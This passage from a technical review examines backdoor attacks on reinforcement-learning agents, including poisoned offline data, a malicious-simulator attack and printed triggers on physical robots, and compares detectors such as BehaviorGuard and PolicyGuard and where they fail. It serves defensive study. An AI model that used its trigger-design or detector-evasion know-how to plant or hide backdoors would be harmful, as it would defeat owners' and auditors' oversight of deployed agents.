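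The training algorithm can also greatly change the results. In MuJoCo tests by Rathbun and colleagues, Half Cheetah agents without a backdoor had an average return of 1,736 with PPO and 14,352 with TD3, another common algorithm. An attack could leave the PPO agents' normal performance unchanged, but that performance would still be far below what the simulated robot can achieve.

### More readings, tied together by physics

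A CartPole agent receives four numbers and chooses between two pushes. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 state variables and three joint torques for the MuJoCo version of Hopper, and 17 variables and six torques for Half Cheetah and the two-legged Walker2D. The agent sets all its torques at once, so an exact target action is much harder to find by chance than in CartPole.

The variables also depend on each other more than they do in CartPole, where the cart can be anywhere on the track whatever the pole is doing. Suppose a one-legged robot has its foot on the ground. The height of its body is then

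$$h = \sum_i \ell_i \cos\theta_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of leg segment $i$ and $\theta_i$ its angle from the vertical. With two segments of 0.5 metres, each tilted by 30 degrees, the height is 0.87 metres. If an attacker overwrites the height with 0.60 and leaves the angles alone, the readings describe a robot whose foot is 27 centimetres below the floor. A reading of 1.10 would be possible, because the robot could be in mid-jump. Both values could be common in normal operation, so whether the state is possible depends on the other readings.

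Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, build their trigger from such a conflict. They pick a variable that is strongly correlated with others and set it to a value that only 5% of the recorded data exceed, leaving the other readings unchanged. The value is ordinary on its own but rarely occurs with those other readings. If the robot is already in a position that produces such a high reading, however, the trigger changes almost nothing. The same is true of the cosine trigger in Acrobot at the start of an episode.

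### Backdoors in recorded walking data

*BAFFLE* and *CS-GBA* both study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions instead of practising in the simulator. The attacker alters part of the data before the victim downloads it. Both studies use MuJoCo recordings of Hopper, Half Cheetah and Walker2D from the public D4RL collection, and *BAFFLE* adds a driving task from the CARLA simulator.

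| | Gong and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of data altered | 10% | 5% |
| Trigger | Three velocity readings at their median values; a small white patch in the driving task | One reading set high, in conflict with the others |
| Action to imitate | The action of an agent trained to earn as little as possible | A nearby variant of the recorded action that should lead to a lower return |
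| Measure of success | Loss of return | Return with the trigger present |

The harmful action changes with the state in both cases, so there is no fixed target action and no attack success rate to compare with those in *UNIDOOR*.

Gong and colleagues tested nine training algorithms. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents lost 9.6% of their performance in Hopper, 3.0% in Walker2D and less than 1% in Half Cheetah and the driving task. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, the average loss was 63.2% in Hopper, 53.9% in Half Cheetah, 64.7% in Walker2D and 47.4% in the driving task. Showing it for one step in every ten caused smaller losses (45.8%, 36.2%, 59.9% and 20.1%, in the same order), even though this meant 100 triggered steps instead of 20 in the 1,000-step robot episodes. Gong and colleagues concluded that one long trigger is more harmful than many short ones.

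Zhao and colleagues later found the opposite for Half Cheetah when they repeated the *BAFFLE* attack with three of the nine algorithms. A trigger lasting 20 consecutive steps reduced the return by only 2 to 3%, while a trigger at one step in every ten reduced it by 22 to 37%. If these three algorithms had also lost only 2 to 3% in the original experiment, the other six would have had to lose about 80% on average to produce the published average of 53.9%. Both papers list the same type of Half Cheetah recording, so the discrepancy probably comes from how the two groups implemented the attack or the training.

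The next table gives the returns for the attack that Zhao and colleagues propose. The agents learned with CQL, an algorithm that avoids actions unlike those in the recorded data.

| Robot | No trigger | One step in 10 | One step in 20 | 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 1,791 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,371 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,256 |

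Walker2D lost 87% of its return when the trigger appeared every 10 steps but only 8% when it appeared every 20, perhaps because the robot can regain its balance in 20 steps but not in 10. The harm from a backdoor would then depend on how quickly the robot recovers, which an attack success rate does not measure.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced their trigger with the median trigger from *BAFFLE* and kept the rest of their attack. In Hopper, the agent's return when no trigger was present fell from 1,941 to 978. They suggest that the agent confused normal states with triggered ones. This fits the overlap estimate, since median values are common. But in *TooBadRL*, median values gave a better combined score in Hopper than the lowest or highest observed values.

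The Hopper result may also have a simpler cause. Altering 10% of the data instead of 5% left the agent with a return of 937, choosing the harmful actions by another method left it with 997, and the complete *BAFFLE* attack left it with 951. Four different changes led to almost the same score. Hopper agents may share a way of failing that a training run can produce by chance. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many runs they averaged.

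They also give no results for clean agents that receive the same false readings. This control matters more for walking robots than for CartPole, because a clean agent may also stumble when it gets contradictory information about its own body.

### An attacker who controls only the simulator

All these attackers can write false rewards, but the developer of a simulator often can't, because the user's own code calculates the rewards. Programs such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive actions and return states. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* proposes an attack called Daze for this situation.

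During training, the malicious simulator adds the trigger to a small share of the states it returns. If the agent responds with an action close enough to the target, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger instead of carrying out the action, and lets the agent choose again. Otherwise, a period of random actions follows, which lasts longer the farther the agent's action was from the target.

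Obeying the trigger is therefore worth about as much as being in the normal state $s$, and disobeying is worth about as much as acting at random. The agent does better by obeying whenever

$$V(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \text{ random}}\bigl[Q(s,a')\bigr],$$

which holds for any agent whose policy is better than chance. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if random behaviour is never optimal in the task, the best policy in the altered simulator obeys every trigger and is also the best policy for the normal task. As in their earlier theorems, triggered states must never arise naturally.

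This method avoids two difficulties described earlier. The agent never experiences the harm that the target action would cause, so even a disastrous action looks safe to it. It also doesn't have to hit a continuous target by luck, because the period of random actions gets shorter as its action gets closer to the target. In Hopper, lengthening these periods raised the attack success rate from 40% to 96% with the same share of triggered states.

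An action counts as a success if every joint is within 0.2 of its target value. This is much looser than the rule in *UNIDOOR*, which requires the straight-line distance between the action and the target to be within 0.05. For a robot with six joints, the set of successful actions is about 50,000 times as large.

In the MuJoCo tests, the target action was a torque of −1 on every joint. This value is at one end of the torque range, where Dai and colleagues found targets easiest to implant. The agents learned with PPO, and the results are averages over five training runs.

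| Measure | Attack | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Daze | 92.4% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Attack success | TrojDRL | 20.3% | 25.6% | 65.5% |
| Attack success | SleeperNets | 3.3% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Return without trigger | No attack | 1,736 | 2,085 | −5.4 |
| Return without trigger | Daze | 1,628 | 2,322 | −5.1 |
| Return without trigger | TrojDRL | 604 | 985 | −15.8 |
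| Return without trigger | SleeperNets | 1,511 | 1,932 | −5.3 |

Daze clearly works here, but its lead over the older attacks is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues tested TrojDRL's reward rule in PyBullet on robots with the same names and measured attack success rates of 95 to 99.5%, even though they defined success more strictly. They combined TrojDRL's fixed reward with their own way of altering states and actions. Rathbun and colleagues instead made the reward depend on the distance from the target, and they say that reward-based attacks may need better adaptations for continuous actions. The older attacks' low scores may reflect this adaptation more than a general weakness of false rewards.

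Daze also disturbed more of the training than the other two attacks. All three put the trigger in 1% of the states, but Daze added random actions in another 2% of the steps in Half Cheetah, 0.3% in Hopper and about 0.2% in Reacher. Rathbun and colleagues report that more poisoning did not help the other two.

The differences in normal performance are mostly small compared with the variation between experiments. When Rathbun and colleagues repeated the Hopper test with the same settings, Daze's return without the trigger was 1,926 instead of 2,322. With TD3, attack success was at least 99.5% for all three robots. The researchers report no loss of normal performance with TD3 either, but the return they give for unpoisoned TD3 agents in Hopper is identical to the PPO figure, including the spread. One of the two figures is probably a copying error, so the claim can't be checked for Hopper.

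### The same attack on physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues also trained agents for two tasks in PyBullet and then ran them on real machines. In Intersection, a small wheeled Turtlebot2 has to wait for another robot to pass before driving on, and the target action is to drive forward at full speed. In Waiter, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table, and the target action is to accelerate while turning left. The agents see only images from a depth camera, which measures how far away things are. The trigger is a foam cross hung in front of the robot. During training, the simulated cross varied slightly in position, size and depth so that the agent would recognise the real one.

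The results table in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* lists these tasks as "real world environments", with attack success rates of 92.3% and 93.2%. These figures come from the simulated training phase. For the physical robots, the study provides videos and records of speed and turning with and without the cross, but no success rate.

In the videos, the Turtlebot2 starts to stop at the intersection, then sees the cross, drives on and hits the other robot. The Fetch robot turns sharply left, crashes and drops the ball. The Turtlebot2 result is more convincing because a clean agent would have little reason to speed up towards an object in its path, but might swerve to avoid one. Testing clean agents with the same cross would show whether the backdoor caused the behaviour. The demonstrations show that a backdoor can survive the move from a simulator to a real robot, but they don't measure how often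 this happens.

### A printed trigger and a sensor the attacker can't reach

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* does give success rates for a physical robot. The robot is a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled machine with a colour camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances in all directions. The agent receives the camera image $x$ and 36 distances $s$, and it sets the robot's forward speed and turning speed. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor. It changes the image to $\tilde{x}$, but the attacker has no control over the distances, so the action is

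$$a = \pi(\tilde{x}, s).$$

An invented example shows how such a trigger can fail. Suppose the robot's turning command is the sum of a camera term and a LiDAR term, where negative values turn it right and positive values turn it left. The patch makes the camera term −1.0. In an open room the LiDAR term is close to zero, so the robot turns right, as the attacker wants. With a wall close on the robot's right, the LiDAR term is +0.9 to steer it away, so the total is −0.1 and the robot drives almost straight. A backdoored network can learn to ignore the LiDAR distances when the patch is in view, but it may do so reliably only for distances like those in its poisoned training data.

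An attacker may control only part of an agent's input in simulation as well as on a real robot. A CartPole trigger that overwrites one variable still works, even though the other three are free to vary. But the CartPole agent receives the same range of readings in training and in use, whereas the TurtleBot3 agent learned in a simulator called Gazebo, whose images and distances differ from those of a real room.

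The study's attack, DGBA, uses an image generator to produce many different patches during training, so the agent learns to respond to a family of patterns. The attacker then prints one of them. In the table, normal performance is the share of trials in which the robot reaches its goal without a collision, and attack success is the share in which it carries out the target behaviour after seeing the patch. All figures come from the physical robot.

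| Attack | PPO: normal performance | PPO: attack success | TRPO: normal performance | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |

When the attacker replaced the generated patches with one fixed patch, DGBA's attack success with PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* attributes this to the changing LiDAR readings. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because varied patches could also prepare the agent for changes in lighting and viewing angle. Leaving out artificial changes in the patches' size and brightness reduced attack success to 56.7%, so the camera image evidently matters a lot. A test with constant LiDAR readings, or with an agent that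 has only a camera, would separate the two effects.

The generator is also trained to favour patches that push the current policy towards the target behaviour, which could explain part of the drop. As with the search in *TooBadRL*, some patches might therefore work even on clean agents, for which the study gives no attack success rate. One of the four target behaviours is driving straight ahead at nearly full speed, which the normal reward already encourages when the way is clear. The others are a left turn, a right turn and a stop, and the published figures don't separate results for the four behaviours.

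The number of trials is also missing. If each rate came from 100 trials, DGBA's 83.5% would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points. Its lead over the other attacks would still be clear, but the differences in normal performance with PPO could be due to chance.

Raising the share of poisoned steps from 5% to 15% increased attack success from 83.5% to 89.4% but lowered normal performance from 89.1% to 81.6%. Larger false rewards involved a similar trade-off in simulation. The study reports no results for the same agents in Gazebo, so it can't show how much reliability the attack lost between simulation and the real robot.

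The attacker also needs more access than the study's description suggests. In that description, the attacker can only add patches to a small part of the training data and can't change the rewards. But the published procedure requires control of the training process, because it takes a finished agent and alternates between normal training and training it directly to produce the target behaviour.

### What the simulated triggers assume about sensors

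In most of the simulated tests, the attacker writes an exact number into the agent's input at a chosen moment. Ma and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker can alter the victim's observations. In the MuJoCo tests of Daze, an extra number at the end of the state, rather than a sensor reading, marks whether the trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues chose this design to compare the attacks without the influence of trigger design, but a real robot would have such an input only if someone built it in.

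The trigger in *BAFFLE*, which sets three velocity readings to their medians, would also be hard to set off on a physical machine. Robots often calculate velocities from several measurements, so disturbing one sensor would not produce three exact values. The attacker would probably need access to the software between the sensors and the policy. Someone with that access might also be able to command the motors directly, and would then gain little from a backdoor.

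A foam cross, a floor patch or a trigger that an opponent shows through its movements needs no such access, but the attacker can't time it as precisely. An object stays in view for as long as the robot faces it, so it can't activate the backdoor on every tenth step, the pattern that did the most damage in the *CS-GBA* results above. The tests with 20 consecutive steps are closer to what a physical object could do, but for Half Cheetah they are the tests on which the two offline studies disagree.

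## How does the choice of trigger and action affect detection?

The owner or auditor of an agent can monitor its return, its observations, its actions and the activity inside its network. The choice of trigger mostly affects whether signs of the backdoor appear in the observations, while the choice of target action affects whether they appear in the actions and the return. The table shows what to expect for six design choices. We inferred these expectations from how each design works, because researchers have tested defences mainly on patches in game screens and on opponents' movements, and rarely on false sensor readings.

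| Design choice | Likely to expose it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A value the task can't produce, such as a CartPole velocity of 100 | A range check | Further training on normal data |
| An ordinary value written over a true reading | A check that the readings fit each other and the previous step | A range check |
| A rare arrangement of real objects | A check on how common the combination is | Range and physics checks |
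| An opponent's movements over several steps | A monitor with memory | Any check on one observation at a time |
| A target action that is common in normal operation | Comparing each action with the situation | Counting actions |
| An extreme target action, such as full torque on every joint | Counting actions | The return on tests without the trigger |

### What the return reveals

Measuring the return is the easiest test, and attackers design backdoors to pass it. Even a real loss can be hard to see. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a backdoored Breakout agent averaged 445 points without the trigger, with a standard deviation of 125 between episodes. Suppose the backdoor had cost it 2% of its score, or about 9 points. To notice a difference of $\Delta$ between two agents four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

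$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

episodes from each agent, which is roughly 3,100 here. The auditor also needs a clean agent for comparison, and two clean agents may well differ by more than 2%.

An active trigger usually lowers the return, but the drop often appears too late to be useful for detection. A CartPole agent under attack drops the pole after about ten steps, or 0.2 seconds. In MountainCar, where every step gives a reward of -1, an attacked episode has the same return as a normal one until about step 127, when a normal agent would have finished. The safety backdoor in *PNAct* raised the return instead.

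Early defences relied on returns all the same. PolicyCleanse (2023), made for competitive games, looks for abnormal total rewards and then trains the agent to unlearn the backdoor. BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) try to reconstruct the trigger and then continue the agent's training to remove its effect. Yu and colleagues reran BIRD and SHINE and measured how much of the lost score each one restored:

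$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{defended score} - \text{attacked score}}{\text{normal score} - \text{attacked score}} .$$

SHINE's average recovery fell from 1.07 against standard attacks to 0.72 against the inception attack, which keeps false rewards within the normal range. BIRD's fell from 0.88 to 0.64. This fits the explanation that both defences need unusual rewards to find the trigger.

*PolicyGuard* reports that PolicyCleanse had an average AUROC of 0.718 across four two-player games. The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team that ran this test was proposing a newer defence.

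### Checking the observations

A range check needs only one comparison per state variable. If it uses the true physical limits, it raises no false alarms and would catch all four CartPole triggers in *UNIDOOR*. An owner who doesn't know the limits could set them from past data, for example by flagging the most extreme 0.1% of values for each variable. False alarms would then add up across variables, and a 500-step episode would produce up to two on average for CartPole, which has four variables, and up to 12 for Bipedal Walker, which has 24.

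Ordinary values pass this check, but many of them still violate the physics of the task. In CartPole, the next position follows from the current position $x_t$ and velocity $v_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.02\,v_t .$$

If the cart is in the middle of the track and the next reading puts it at 1, it would have had to move at a speed of 50, about five times the highest speed it could reach. Comparing successive readings would therefore expose many false values that look normal on their own. It would not expose a trigger made of real objects, because the sensor readings are then accurate. None of the four studies discussed here tests a range check or a physics check.

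Researchers have instead tested a filter from 2022 that learns from clean data how observations normally vary and removes everything else. If $P$ is the filter and the trigger changes the state by $d$, the agent receives

$$P(s + d) = Ps + Pd .$$

The filter works only to the extent that it makes $Pd$ small. It can discard much of a game image, but almost nothing from a Pendulum agent's observation, which has only three readings.

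Li and colleagues applied the filter to agents with TooBadRL's backdoors in Acrobot, Bipedal Walker, Pendulum and Hopper. The combined score fell by 1.1% to 5.8%. This score is a poor measure of a defence because it falls both when the filter blocks the trigger and when it harms normal performance. But such a small fall shows that the filter did little of either.

The same filter had much larger effects on images. In the Breakout tests by Yu and colleagues, it partly protected the agent, raising the score with the trigger present from 33 to 221, but it also cut the score without the trigger by about half, from 445 to 212.

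### Searching for the trigger

An auditor can search for inputs that activate a backdoor before an attack occurs. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to the input that makes a network give the same output every time. Li and colleagues report that it found no triggers in their four tasks.

They suggest that the agents may not respond to the trigger in the same way in every state, which would make the trigger hard to isolate. This doesn't fit their results well, since the agents took the target action in 94 to 100% of triggered observations. They also report no test in which Neural Cleanse found any trigger in these tasks, so the tool may not work there. Neural Cleanse did poorly on images too. In *PolicyGuard*, its average AUROC in three Atari games was 0.714. When Yu and colleagues used it to defend a Breakout agent, the agent scored 23 with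 the trigger present, compared with 33 without any defence.

For agents with a few sensor readings, a more direct search is affordable. The following is a proposal and not a published test. The auditor records $N$ normal states, overwrites variable $j$ with a value $v$ in all of them, and calculates how often the agent chooses its most frequent action:

$$S_j(v) = \max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\pi(s_i[j \leftarrow v]) = a\bigr].$$

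A single-variable trigger with a success rate of 95% gives a value of at least about 0.95. With 1,000 states and 100 values per variable, the search takes 400,000 network evaluations for CartPole and 2.4 million for Bipedal Walker. For continuous actions, the auditor would look for values that make the agent's actions almost identical in all states.

A clean agent can also have a high $S_j(v)$, so the auditor needs a clean agent for comparison, or at least an idea of which responses make sense. A range check would complement a search over normal values by covering the impossible values that the search leaves out.

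The number of evaluations needed to search for a trigger rises quickly when the trigger sets several variables. Bipedal Walker has 276 pairs of variables, and testing 100 values of each variable in every pair would take 2.76 billion evaluations. Triggers spread over time add more combinations.

Several backdoors in one agent are easier to notice than one, but harder to remove. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of finding each of four triggers, independently of the others. It finds at least one 94% of the time, which is enough to reject the agent, but it finds all four only 6% of the time.

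### Watching the actions

If the target action is rare in normal operation, counting actions may reveal an active backdoor. A running robot has little reason to apply full torque to all six joints at once, so 20 such steps in a row would stand out. In CartPole, by contrast, the agent pushes left and right all the time, so a detector would need to know the pole's position to tell whether a push to the right was suspicious.

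BehaviorGuard, the defence that Yu and colleagues propose, monitors the probabilities the agent gives to its actions. From clean runs, it learns the average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. At every step, it measures how far the current probabilities $p_k$ are from those averages:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2 .$$

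Suppose an action's probability averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If a trigger raises it to 0.98, that action adds 288 to the drift. A confident CartPole agent gives each push a probability near 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation near 0.5. The drift is then about 1 at every step, whether the push is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't depend on the state. Yu and colleagues did not test CartPole, but based on this calculation, the drift would probably be of little use there.

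For each run, BehaviorGuard combines the average drift with the share of steps whose drift value is rare in clean runs. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than in 95% of clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 causes a false alarm. A separate part of the system corrects actions while the agent is running. If the drift stays high for several steps, this part replaces the agent's action half of the time with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

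The tests cover TrojDRL's image patches in four Atari games, BackdooRL's opponent movements in three competitive games, and a texture trigger in a cooperative game with agents trained using QMIX and COMA. The table gives average scores for Atari and win rates for the other games, each over 1,000 episodes.

| Task | No trigger: undefended | No trigger: defended | Trigger: undefended | Trigger: defended |
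|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 465.2 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 775.1 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 1,672.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 51.0% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 49.4% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Cooperative, QMIX | 99.1% | 98.5% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
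| Cooperative, COMA | 95.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

BehaviorGuard restored nearly all of the lost performance and barely reduced the agents' performance when no trigger was present. It also did well against attacks that weakened the older defences, including one with a sequential trigger, a patch that moved through the four corners of the screen in four steps.

| Attack | Recovery: BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
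|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Inception attack | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Sequential trigger, one agent | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sequential trigger, cooperating agents | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

In Atari, BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes to defend 1,000 episodes, including preparation, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE. It added about 18% to the running time during play.

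In Breakout, the defended agent scored 73 points more with the trigger present than the undefended agent did without it. Chance can't explain a gap that large over 1,000 episodes. Yu and colleagues attribute recoveries above 1 to "regularization effects", but the reference actions may be a simpler explanation. If a game unfolds much the same way each time, replaying the usual actions from good runs could by itself produce a high score. In CartPole, a list of actions by time step would help much less, because the right push depends on how the pole is leaning at that moment.

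BehaviorGuard had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four Atari games and of 0.96 to 0.98 in the three competitive games. In the competitive games, it detected 88 to 92% of triggered episodes at a false alarm rate of 1%. These results used an extra measure of how abruptly the drift changes in response to an opponent. Without that measure, detection at the same false alarm rate fell to between 45 and 52%.

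A 1% false alarm rate can still be a burden when attacks are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger and the system detects 90% of such episodes, only about 8% of alarms will be real.

Yu and colleagues also claim that a backdoor leaves traces in the agent's actions before anyone uses the trigger. Such traces would be very valuable to an auditor, but the figures for the competitive games don't test this claim because they compare clean episodes with triggered ones. Detecting the traces also depends on where the clean runs come from. If they come from the suspect agent itself, any permanent traces become part of the baseline and the drift can't reveal them. If they come from another agent, the owner needs a trustworthy agent for the same task, and may then not need the suspect agent.

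The formula also requires discrete actions. The agents in the competitive games have continuous actions, and Yu and colleagues list extending their action correction to such agents as future work. It is therefore unclear how they obtained the results for those games.

### Comparing each action with the situation

PolicyGuard evaluates each action together with the observations that led to it. The owner doesn't need access to the agent's network, only recordings of the agent in a clean environment (here, 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps). A second network condenses the history up to each step, including the latest action, into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, then measures how unfamiliar that list is.

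With a single recorded step at a distance $d$ and no measurement noise, the uncertainty would be

$$1 - k^2, \qquad k = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. At a distance of half $\ell$ the uncertainty is 0.22, and at twice $\ell$ it is 0.98. Because the model was built for complete episodes, PolicyGuard completes the current one with the endings of many recorded episodes and averages the results, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter.

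*PolicyGuard* gives a proof that triggered steps have a higher expected uncertainty than normal ones. The proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther from every reference point in the model, which is most of what it needs to show. Even with that assumption, the conclusion doesn't always follow. For example, if two reference points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, a step with a similarity of 0.9 to both has an uncertainty of 0.147, while a more distant step with similarities of 0.85 and 0.6 has an uncertainty of only 0.134. The evidence for PolicyGuard therefore comes from its experiments.

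The study uses TrojDRL's patches as triggers in three Atari games and BackdooRL's opponent movements as triggers in four two-player games. It also includes a hard-coded version of each attack, in which an if-statement switches to a separate failing policy when the trigger appears. The table gives the average AUROC for each type of trigger. STRIP, another method from image classification, needs the agent's action probabilities.

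| Detector | Patch, learned | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent, learned | Opponent, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |

STRIP was the best detector of learned patch triggers, but both it and PolicyCleanse failed against the hard-coded version. PolicyGuard worked equally well on both versions because the agent's behaviour is unusual in either case.

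Individual results are less consistent. In Run to Goal with ants, PolicyGuard's AUROC is 0.766 for the learned backdoor in the main comparison, but above 0.85 in the study's test of different trigger lengths.

The false alarm rate is the main practical problem. Against the inception attack, PolicyGuard detected 75.3% of triggered steps in Pong and 79.6% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps, or around 20 in a 200-step episode. An owner could wait for at least three alarms within four steps. If errors were independent, this rule would still detect about 74% of four-step activations in Pong and cut the false alarm rate to about 0.4%. Errors in neighbouring steps are probably related, so the real improvement would be smaller. The delay could be acceptable in these games, where *PolicyGuard* found that agents usually need at least seven to ten bad steps to fail.

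PolicyGuard raises alarms but does not change the agent's actions, so the study does not report how acting on them would affect normal performance. If the owner replaced the agent's action with a safe one at every alarm, about one normal action in ten would change.

The experiments also don't establish what PolicyGuard responds to. A patch or a strangely behaving opponent makes the situation unfamiliar even if the agent reacts correctly, and the study doesn't report alarm rates for clean agents that see the same triggers. A detector that responds to anything new would still catch many attacks but would also raise alarms about harmless changes. Adding strong random noise to the observations made detection much less accurate.

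No one has reported a test of PolicyGuard on CartPole-type triggers. A velocity of 100 should produce very high uncertainty before the agent acts. A false reading with an ordinary value would be harder to detect if the target action is also the sensible response to it. Neither the reading nor the action would be unusual, so only a comparison with earlier readings or another sensor would help.

*PolicyGuard* also tests its detector against attackers who know how it works. In two of the two-player games, they couldn't achieve a working backdoor, good normal performance and low uncertainty at the same time. The result is encouraging, but it covers few games and only attacks designed by one research team. Yu and colleagues leave such tests of BehaviorGuard to future work.

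### Looking inside the network

Some detectors measure how strongly the network's internal units respond. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* took this approach in 2024. According to Yu and colleagues, it can detect well-hidden triggers while the agent is running but can't correct the agent's behaviour.

Ma and colleagues cite state distributions and network activity, both recorded without the trigger, as evidence that UNIDOOR's backdoors are stealthy. Clean and backdoored agents had near-identical state distributions over 10,000 steps. Maps of their network activity were indistinguishable. These maps were made with t-SNE, a method that reduces many measurements to two dimensions and tries to keep similar points together.

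This shows that ordinary testing would miss the backdoor. In CartPole, 10,000 steps are only about 20 full episodes, but running more wouldn't reveal the backdoor if the trigger value never occurs in normal operation. The comparison doesn't show whether a search that deliberately feeds the agent unusual values would find it. Overlap on a two-dimensional map also doesn't rule out differences among the 64 units in each layer of the network.

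An active trigger might be easy to see in the outputs of the network's first layer. These networks use tanh units, and at the start of training the weights from the four CartPole readings to the first layer have a typical size of 0.18. A velocity of 100 then gives most units an input far above 2 or far below −2, where tanh is almost flat, so their outputs are close to −1 or 1. Normal readings are too small to have this effect. Training changes the weights, but the pattern would probably remain, and a plot that included triggered states could confirm it. A trigger such as a leg sensor reading of 0 would not produce this pattern.

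An owner can also continue training the agent on clean data to try to erase the backdoor. Ma and colleagues did this for 1 million steps in Acrobot and 5 million in Pendulum. Attack success fell gradually and normal performance hardly changed, but the backdoor remained. A variant that keeps changing the learning rate (how much the network changes at each update) badly damaged normal performance. The main text and appendix of *UNIDOOR* give conflicting accounts of whether this variant weakened the backdoor more than ordinary training did.

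The choice of trigger probably matters here, because clean training directly corrects the agent's response only in states that occur during it. Acrobot's cosine trigger does occur during clean training, so the agent would soon learn that the target action is wrong there. If the trigger were an impossible value, the agent would never encounter it, and the backdoor could fade only as a side effect of other changes to the network. Ma and colleagues don't say which triggers they used in this experiment, so their results can't test this idea.

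Side effects can be strong, however. When Yu and colleagues retrained agents with TrojDRL's patch, the score with the trigger present rose from 114 to 752 in Space Invaders, slightly above the normal score of 722. In Breakout it rose from 33 to 309, well below normal. In Pong it rose only from 2.1 to 3.0, while the score without the trigger fell from 16.9 to 7.1. Retraining can therefore remove a backdoor, weaken it or mainly harm the agent, and an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure what retraining did to the backdoor.
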